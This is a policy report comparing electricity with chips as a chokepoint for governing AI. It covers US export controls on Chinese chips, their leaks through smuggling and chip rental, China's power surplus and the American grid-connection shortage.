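# Energy compared with chips as a chokepoint for governing AI

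## What makes an input a chokepoint for AI

Training a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, which means adjusting it against enormous quantities of data, takes specialised chips and the electricity to power them. So does running the finished model for its users. People in the field call this computing capacity "compute". More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so governments that want to hold back a rival or monitor the riskiest projects have looked for a point in the supply of compute where they could intervene. They have mostly chosen chips. The United States, for example, uses export controls, under which companies need a government licence to sell the most advanced chips to China or cannot sell them there at all. A newer idea is to control electricity too, through power plants, grid connections, sites and fuel. Some people think this would give governments a second,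 independent way to control AI. Others think power is too abundant and too easy to replace for that to work.

### Chips and power in a data center

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses AI chips: processors for AI work, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Operators pack the chips into servers and the servers into racks the size of fridges, then link the racks with fast networking so that thousands of chips can work on one model at once. The chips give off intense heat, so a good part of any site consists of pumps, fans, chillers and cooling towers, alongside batteries and backup generators. Much of that equipment draws power as well. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the chips' own share of a site's electricity at less than half, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts it at about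 40%. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI and its hardware.)

The usual unit of comparison is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Nvidia sells it in eight-chip servers that each draw 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A hundred thousand chips fill 12,500 of these servers, which together draw 127.5 megawatts (MW). Storage, cooling and the network between servers add 20 to 50% at a typical site, so the whole facility would need roughly 150 to 190 MW. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates the power use of a 1 GW site with that of around a million American homes.

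Estimates of a site's size often refer to "IT power", the power capacity for the computing hardware alone. By that measure, the largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 1,475,000 H100s. The table compares it with the next four sites and with a much smaller campus in Inner Mongolia where the Chinese company Huawei runs its own Ascend chips (figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, 2026). The last column shows compute divided by power.

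| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

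New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, which may explain the difference. Horinger has less than half as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2. These figures are all outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives an 80% chance that a figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so neighbouring rows could easily be in the wrong order.

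In September 2024, the largest AI site by compute had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute has since doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. The ratio of compute to power has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is consistent with the 40% annual improvement in energy efficiency that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware. This means the same power supply can support more AI each year.

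### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A chokepoint is an input that a few actors can withhold and that those cut off cannot soon replace. People discussing AI and energy often confuse this with a bottleneck, which is an input in short supply, but a shortage alone does not give anyone control.

An input works as a chokepoint only if some authority can refuse it to one applicant while approving another, and the refused applicant has no alternative. The current shortage of grid connections, the approved physical links through which a site draws power from the public network, is a bottleneck instead. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have run short of these connections and have turned to generating power on site, typically from natural gas. The shortage slows every developer waiting for a connection, whether careful or reckless, and a company with enough money can get around it.

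An input can also be a chokepoint without being a bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto chips. Even if ASML built more machines than anybody wanted, the Dutch government could still shut out a particular buyer by refusing an export licence.

AI chips have been both scarce and subject to government control. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders, and in the same period the United States barred some buyers from getting the chips at all. The next shortage, of electricity, isn't evidence that governments can use electricity to control AI, though they might be able to. People may readily assume they can because scarcity and control coincided for chips.

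### Four properties, for chips and for electricity

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments have reason to regulate AI through compute because it has a combination of four properties that data, algorithms and people lack. Outsiders can find large amounts of compute (detectability), its holders can keep others from using it (excludability), regulators can count it (quantifiability), and a handful of firms dominate its production (supply chain concentration). The paper is about chips and treats electricity mainly as a clue to where they are, but the same four criteria can be applied to electricity.

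The two inputs are hard to separate on detectability. The paper argues that a big AI site is hard to hide partly because it draws so much power and has to go through "a complex permitting and power allocation process". Outsiders looking for data centers rely on the same clue, and Epoch AI's analysts have assessed two sites without seeing a chip. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the cooling equipment at that site pointed to about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines to about 900 MW, while the owner's filing for a stock-market listing implied at least 830 MW for the GPU servers. These estimates are close, given how different the evidence behind them is. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that one building had started operating partly from the blur of its cooling fans in a satellite picture and the cars parked out front.

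Power use is less helpful for detecting AI training when the work is spread across smaller sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a government that secretly violates a ban on large training runs by dividing 100,000 H100s among twenty linked sites, a technique known as distributed training. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be hard to pick out when roughly 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW. Most of the electricity that data centers used at the time went to work other than AI, so high power use was weak evidence of AI training. They conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory onwards and use searches for data centers as a supplement. They acknowledge that it is uncertain how well distributed training will work at that scale, though a state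 that wanted to cheat could probably tolerate some inefficiency. Public searches miss even some large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, though an intelligence agency would presumably find more.

Chips and electricity differ less in excludability than they seem to. Whoever holds a chip decides who may use it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Electricity is similar, since a utility can refuse to connect a site or disconnect it later. Sastry and colleagues mention unplugging the chip as a crude way to exclude a user. Electricity is the better instrument in one respect, because it must be supplied continuously and the supplier can stop it at any time. A government that controls chip sales can act only before the shipment leaves, and the buyer then has the chips for years. However, a government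 can cut off electricity only where it governs. The US government can keep American chips from a laboratory in Hohhot, but it does not control the power stations there. Cutting the power is also indiscriminate, because most data centers run other work besides AI and all of it would stop.

Both inputs are easy to measure. A regulator can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, and can meter electricity continuously without sending an inspector into the server hall. But megawatts are a poor proxy for compute. Suppose a law applied to every site above 100 MW of IT power. Based on the table, a site just under the limit would have about 48,000 H100-equivalents if it resembled Horinger and about 124,000 if it resembled Abilene. Both numbers would rise each year as hardware improved, unless the government kept lowering the limit.

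Concentration is where electricity does worst. The shares that Sastry and colleagues collected date from 2020 to 2023, but they give the picture:

| Step in making AI chips | Leading firm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design of data-center GPUs | Nvidia (United States) | over 90% |
| Contract manufacture of advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% in 2020; Samsung had the rest |
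| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |

The Nvidia figure covers only GPUs and leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Those companies have reduced Nvidia's dominance in chip design but not ASML's in EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop and would be hard for a newcomer to match. No supplier has comparable control over electricity. Power plants can generate it from gas, coal, uranium, wind or sunlight in practically every country, and a data center can generate its own, although only a few firms build the largest turbines.

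Energy's lack of concentration probably matters more than a single row in a scorecard would suggest, because the other three properties depend on concentration. AI chips are small and easy to hide, but inspectors can hope to track them because they all come from a few factories, fewer than twenty according to Scher and Thiergart. Electricity has too many sources for inspectors to track it this way.

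Chips and electricity also share a weakness as chokepoints, because a small, specialised and dangerous model would need little of either. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Adding an energy control to a chip control would not help against such small models.

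### Which input is scarce?

A data center needs chips and power in fixed proportion, or nearly so. The compute it can deliver is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

**compute = min(chips × output per chip, power × output per watt)**

The total amount of AI computation is the smaller of what the available chips could do with unlimited electricity and what the available electricity could run with unlimited chips. The input that sets this limit is called the binding constraint, and adding more of the other input does not increase the total.

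A server with eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so a megawatt of IT power runs about 784 chips. The table follows two hypothetical operators, one short of chips and the other short of power, as a government takes resources away from each.

| | H100s owned | IT power (MW) | H100s the power can run | Compute (H100s running) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator short of chips** | 50,000 | 200 | 157,000 | 50,000 |
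| after losing half its power | 50,000 | 100 | 78,000 | 50,000 |
| after losing three-quarters of its power | 50,000 | 50 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| **Operator short of power** | 200,000 | 100 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| after losing a quarter of its chips | 150,000 | 100 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| after losing 70% of its chips | 60,000 | 100 | 78,000 | 60,000 |

The operator that is short of chips can lose half its electricity without losing any compute. Its 50,000 chips need only 64 MW, so an energy control has no effect until the supply falls below that. Taking 5,000 of those chips would immediately cut its compute by a tenth. A regulator could confiscate 120,000 chips from the operator that is short of power without reducing its compute, but every megawatt that operator lost would idle 784 more chips.

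A control on the slack input still sets a ceiling. If the first operator found a new source of chips, a 100 MW limit that had not constrained it for years would stop it at 78,000 chips. So a government might reasonably impose an energy control before it has any effect, provided the government expects the chip shortage to end and the operator cannot find other power in the meantime.

Export controls on chips restrict quality as well as number, and worse chips usually do less computation per watt, so the controls reduce both terms of the formula. Horinger's 170 MW supports 81,000 H100-equivalents, whereas the same power would support about 200,000 at Colossus 2's ratio. At Horinger's ratio, a country has to build roughly two and a half times as much power for the same compute. A country with spare electricity can do that, but it will still be short of chips.

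The formula is a simplification. Operators can run chips below full power and lose some speed, so the two cases are not sharply distinct, and real sites also run short of memory, networking equipment and staff. It is still good enough for judging which control would be effective in a given place and year.

### The two positions

People who favour energy controls point to the size of the sites. A data center of several hundred megawatts needs land, cooling, substations and usually a grid connection, and its owner needs permissions that governments already know how to grant and refuse. People can copy software and smuggle chips, but it is hard to build a gigawatt of electrical plant in secret. Supporters generally accept that electricity is less concentrated than chips, and they don't propose energy controls as a substitute for chip controls. They want both, because the two would fail in different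 circumstances. A developer with smuggled chips, for example, would still need electricity to run them.

The opposing view is that power is too easy to replace to be a chokepoint. Ostrovsky reasons that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too, if necessary by building gas turbines within months. In December 2025, four of Ostrovsky's colleagues at Epoch AI had likewise argued that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. On this view, companies that can pay to get around a power shortage can also pay to get around government controls on power.

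Companies' ability to buy their way around a grid queue is weak evidence that they could get around a government's refusal. Bypassing a queue is legal, whereas a company that a government had deliberately refused would need fuel, turbines and a pollution permit, and might have to get the permit from the same government. Within one country, the disagreement is therefore about whether the authority that can refuse a grid connection could and would refuse the substitutes too. Across borders, the sceptics have a much stronger case, because a state that wants an AI program will not cut off its own electricity.

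### Three questions for each case

General argument doesn't settle this, and the record of actual shortages and restrictions is more use. Each case raises the same three questions.

For an input to be a chokepoint, an identifiable actor must have the legal power and practical means to refuse it to one user while supplying another. Pointing to a full grid does not identify such an actor. It also matters whether the actor is in the same country as the user, because that determines whether the input gives control over domestic companies or foreign rivals.

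An input's value as a chokepoint depends on how quickly the other side could replace it. A control remains effective for most purposes if a substitute would take ten years, but is little more than a nuisance if it would take four months. The quality and quantity of the substitute also matter. Huawei has a replacement for Nvidia's chips, but each one does less and it has too few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) as Huawei in 2026, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

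Even if a control on an input fails to stop a project, it may still reveal the project to the authorities, and evading the control can leave traces. For example, a company that replaces its grid connection with gas turbines disappears from the utility's records but may appear in pollution permits and satellite images.

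## China: plentiful electricity and restricted chips

By most accounts, China has more electricity than its AI companies can use, while American law keeps the best chips from them. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on which input matters more, but other factors complicate the comparison. Chinese companies also differ from American ones in money, staff and methods, some restricted chips have reached China anyway, and in 2026 the Chinese government turned away chips that the American government had approved for sale. Still, the restrictions are now four years old, which is long enough to see how much spare electricity can help a country short of chips.

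### How the American controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may send abroad. It grades a chip by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is just under 16,000. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to send China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker chips that pack their performance into a small area.

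A licence requirement can be anything from a formality to a ban, depending on how officials treat applications. They refuse nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review". The government can therefore allow or block the trade without changing the threshold, as it did in January 2026.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of them. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) does. In October 2023 BIS applied the rule to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions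 on Advanced Chips*, any foundry making chips for them now needs a BIS licence before delivering.

China could get around the chip controls by making its own chips, so the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, dates the restriction on EUV machines to 2018. The October 2022 rule, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered other equipment too. The equipment controls depend on allies more than the chip controls do, because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes an April 2026 bill that would tighten the American rules and bring the Netherlands and Japan into line with them.

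### Four years of changes

The rules have moved in both directions since 2022.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Closed the gap through which Nvidia had sold the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Told foundries to check who was behind orders for advanced chips; published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme |
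| April to July 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, then agreed to allow them; announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies; formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule |

Under the 2022 threshold, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. After BIS removed the link-speed test, Nvidia designed the H20, which fell below the limit on processing power but had fast memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them. RAND criticizes officials for taking months to act on the H20 despite warnings that it enabled new reasoning capabilities.

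The H200 was a larger concession, because Nvidia had not weakened it for the Chinese market. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second eligible for case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American users. An independent American laboratory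 has to test samples, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must also report each chip's peak power consumption, although the two limits concern only processing and memory.

Few of these chips reached the Chinese mainland. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described July deliveries as negligible, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. By then, the obstacle was largely Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips had arrived at ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to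 Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in one quarter. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

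The chips in Hong Kong help show whether China is short of electricity or chips. If an H200 server draws about as much power as an H100 server, 600,000 H200 chips would need around 765 MW of IT power. They would provide at least seven times the compute of Huawei's Horinger campus. Electricity did not cause the delay. A legal sale needed the consent of two governments, and either could withhold it.

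US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another explanation on 20 November, citing a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies as the country builds its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes his view that China is "probably many years behind". The low sales probably reflect Beijing's industrial policy more than any surplus of chips, since Reuters found that Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing while their government held back imports.

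### Where the controls leaked

In the worst known failure of the export controls, a Chinese company acting as a front for Huawei ordered chips from the manufacturer TSMC, which, according to RAND, failed to do basic checks. Huawei obtained about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. RAND estimates that together they could provide as much computing power as a million H100s.

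The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

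Smuggling has been a smaller source of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers got more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, and mentions reports suggesting tens of thousands more in 2025. Even if all the 2024 chips were H100s, they would amount to about a tenth of what Huawei obtained through TSMC. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the big American companies.

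Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory. They learned in July 2024 that Washington planned to restrict it, but the rule did not appear until December. RAND says that in the meantime they bought enough for the next few years.

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently still rent them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

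The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses that position. A data center anywhere in the world now needs a BIS licence if it uses restricted chips to give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a calculation that this limit equals about 750 H100s. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, unless an American company owns the buyer.

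It is too early to know how well this will work. BIS claims its October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Enforcement will depend on whether data centers know who ultimately owns their customers.

Electricity records would be little help in enforcing it. A cluster of 750 H100s draws less than 1 MW, far below the level at which power use reveals a data center. The records may be more useful for the large sites. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would let officials compare the two.

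### The compute gap and Huawei's part in it

In spring 2025, RAND put the American share of compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. (The same commentary elsewhere says "roughly 10 times".) A narrower gap appears in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, based on figures for shipments and installed chips from the industry analysts SemiAnalysis. The Chinese total consisted of:

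| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 790,000 |
| Nvidia H20 and B20 (projection for 2024 and 2025) | 1,900,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C (projection for 2024 and 2025) | 1,900,000 |

CSIS's three-to-one ratio understates the American lead in compute because it counts all chips equally, regardless of speed. The projection also assumed deliveries of the H20 that Washington interrupted in 2025, but it left out smuggled and rented chips. RAND's higher ratio seems more accurate and is consistent with Epoch AI's data. *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies alone (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute Epoch tracked worldwide at the end of 2025.

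TSMC's 3 million dies could have supplied most or all of those needed for Huawei's projected 1.9 million chips. A 910B contains one main die and a 910C contains two, so Huawei would have needed between 1.9 and 3.8 million. The projection may therefore reflect one failure of enforcement more than the capacity of Chinese factories to replace the chips China cannot buy.

Those factories can make advanced chips, but with difficulty. SMIC, China's leading foundry, surprised many experts in 2022 by reaching the 7-nanometre generation with older lithography machines. It split each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printed them over one another. According to CSIS, Huawei also has a prototype EUV machine in testing and was reportedly aiming for volume production by 2027. RAND puts the TSMC-made Ascends about four years behind the best American chips. Memory also limits Huawei, which has far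 less of it than Nvidia.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, says memory, advanced packaging (joining dies and memory into a working unit) and logic chips will decide whether China catches up. It concedes that the United States has little direct leverage over memory and packaging. Even so, Epoch AI reports that Huawei has recently overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, partly because Nvidia has had so little it could sell there.

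The chip shortage has not kept Chinese companies from training strong models. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from more than a year to two or three months while Washington was tightening its controls. RAND expected something like this because a single training run takes only a fraction of a country's chips, which lets China concentrate its limited supply on a few important projects. RAND thinks the shortage instead limits how many companies can compete, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

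The popularity of Chinese models doesn't reliably show how much compute China has. FDD Action reports that Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, rose from about 1% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026. But many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and a customer in another country can run one on Nvidia chips.

### Electricity as a "solved problem"

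After touring China's AI centers in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given". Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, also interviewed David Fishman, who studies the Chinese power industry. Fishman said that China's electricity demand grows by more in an average year than Germany's total annual consumption. China's reserve margin, its generating capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80 to 100%, whereas American regional grids typically keep about 15%. If data centers outgrew the supply of renewable power, China could use idle coal plants.

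Ma says she is no energy expert, and the comparison of reserve margins probably overstates China's advantage, because much of its capacity is solar and wind, which cannot run on demand. But the general picture is hard to dispute. Graylin also reports that China builds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Fishman attributes this to planning, in which the state pays for power plants and transmission before the demand exists and accepts that some projects will fail. American investors usually want their money back within three to five years, but power projects can take a decade to build and pay off.

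No foreign government can cut off this electricity. Beijing could cut off AI companies, as it has done with cryptocurrency miners, but it wants them to grow, and according to Fishman it regards data centers as a convenient way to use surplus power.

The surplus may also make Chinese AI harder to monitor. CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near big hydroelectric dams, where their consumption would blend in with normal industrial use. China has many legitimate loads of several hundred megawatts, so an illicit one would be hard to find. Nobody has shown that China is hiding clusters this way, and Epoch AI was able to observe a lot at Horinger, but that site is not concealed.

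### How much power weaker chips need

According to RAND, matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might require 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. RAND expects the Chinese cluster to use more energy but does not say how much. Power measurements at existing data centers give a reasonable estimate of how much extra energy the less efficient chips would use.

The cluster of 300,000 Ascend 910Cs is equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. It contains 600,000 dies, and RAND equates 3 million of Huawei's dies with a million H100s, or three dies to one H100. By RAND's comparison, the 100,000 B200s are also equivalent to about 200,000 H100s.

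Next, the power. The table applies Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power to the B200s and Horinger's to the Ascends.

| | B200 cluster | Ascend 910C cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 1,180 | 480 |
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 420 |
| IT power per chip (kW) | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The Chinese cluster needs about 250 MW more. Cooling and other overheads of 20 to 50% raise that to between 300 and 375 MW. Running continuously for a year, the cluster would use roughly 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) more, or 3 billion kilowatt-hours.

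Germany uses around 500 TWh of electricity a year. If Fishman is right that Chinese demand grows by more than that annually, it grows by the cluster's extra 3 TWh every two or three days. At an assumed price of 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity needed to use Ascends would cost under $200 million a year, which is modest for a project of this size.

These numbers are rough. Horinger may not have the same mix of Ascend chips as RAND's hypothetical cluster, and Epoch AI's estimates of both compute and power could be far off. But the conclusion would hold even if the true penalty were five times larger, because China would still add that much demand in about two weeks.

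The calculation assumes that Huawei can deliver 300,000 chips. If it can deliver only 100,000, the cluster would have about 67,000 H100-equivalents and need 140 MW. Another 10 GW of generating capacity would not increase its computing power, because cheap electricity can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them.

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). To match all of them at Horinger's efficiency, China would need about 31 GW of IT power, or 37 to 47 GW with overheads. That is less than the growth in its electricity demand in an average year, which is 500 TWh, or a constant 57 GW. It would also need 22.5 million Ascend 910Cs, about twelve times as many chips as CSIS projected that Huawei would make in 2024 and 2025.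 China could plausibly find the electricity within a year, but it is not expected to get that many chips so soon.

### Objections to relying on the chip controls

Many critics argue that the controls have pushed China into building the industry that they were meant to hold back. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* judges that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals but clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Graylin adds that Washington will have less to bargain with as China depends less on American technology. Trump made a similar point in November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", but also that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

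The case of the H200 counts against this argument. Washington offered China good chips and Beijing kept most of them out, which suggests that Chinese leaders would pursue self-reliance whether or not Americans were willing to sell. Critics can answer that Beijing learned from the earlier bans not to depend on American chips, and the evidence doesn't settle which side is right. Their argument is weaker against the controls on chipmaking equipment, which limit Huawei's ability to supply the customers it gains from the ban on Nvidia's chips.

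In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Gupta and Reddie criticize the controls on different grounds, arguing that compute is a poor measure of danger. The Ukrainian military uses small models on cheap processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China has assembled a dataset for training software to identify radars and missile components on American and allied warships, a task that doesn't require a giant cluster. Gupta and Reddie also note that DeepSeek and Tencent trained leading models on chips that complied with the export rules. Governments that define danger by computing power will miss such systems, and will be tempted to trade the limits away because nobody has specified what the limits are meant to prevent.

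The military examples are persuasive, and they count equally against controls on electricity. The DeepSeek example is less persuasive. The H800 had nearly all of the H100's processing power and was legal because the 2022 threshold was badly set, so DeepSeek's success with it is weak evidence that a company could do the same without powerful chips. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which matters for cyberattacks or automated research even if a smaller country can train an equally good model. Gupta and Reddie's argument is strong against treating compute as the only measure of risk, but it does not rule out compute controls aimed at the largest general-purpose systems.

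One objection to the chip controls is that they have only delayed a contest that China is better equipped to win. If Chinese factories eventually produce enough chips, power could become the binding constraint, and China would have plenty of it while American companies waited for grid connections. Fishman expects the gap in energy infrastructure to keep growing.

China's electricity surplus could become decisive, but this is unlikely before the end of the decade. Huawei would first need to make many times more chips without TSMC's help, and Epoch AI expects it to still be far behind Nvidia on high-bandwidth memory in 2028. American companies would also have to be so short of power that they could not run the better chips they already have access to, even as those chips become more efficient. Beyond this decade, the outcome depends mainly on how fast China's chip factories improve, so the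 controls on equipment and memory that now limit its chip supply would also determine when its extra electricity becomes an advantage.

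## The United States: whether a power shortage limits AI or only delays it

The United States has the opposite problem to China. Its companies can buy the best chips, but many struggle to find enough electricity to run them. Control over electricity could be very useful to a government if the shortage limits how much AI the country can build, but it would be less useful if companies can solve the problem by spending more and waiting a little.

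### The case that electricity is the binding constraint

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) argues that electricity limits American computing capacity more than anything else does, and that the largest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites for "speed-to-power", the time until a site gets electricity, and care much less about the price of power or land. When xAI could not get grid power quickly in Memphis, it rented mobile gas generators, which cost far more to run than a large power station.

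CSIS finds that reliable generating capacity in the United States has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk, even though total capacity has risen by 172 GW, to 1,318 GW. Grid operators have to plan for the hours of highest demand, so they discount each type of plant according to how far they can rely on it in those hours. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity, 84% of a coal plant's, 78% of a gas plant's, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. By that measure, it takes about 6.5 GW of solar panels to replace 1 GW of coal. CSIS reached its finding by applying PJM's discounts to the whole country.

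This did little harm while demand was also flat. Now, according to CSIS, the country has effectively no spare capacity, and every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of reliable generation in the same region. Data from SemiAnalysis suggest that more than 80 GW of data centers could open by 2030.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck but attributes it to the process of connecting to the grid. Before a grid operator connects a new plant or a large customer, it has to study how the connection would change the flow of power, and the utility then has to upgrade any equipment that would overload. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005. By 2023 the wait was 55 months, of which reaching a signed agreement typically took 34. These figures don't show how long data centers wait, but a region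 that is short of generation can't serve many new data centers until new plants connect. CSIS reports that data centers wait up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, though that is at the long end of the range.

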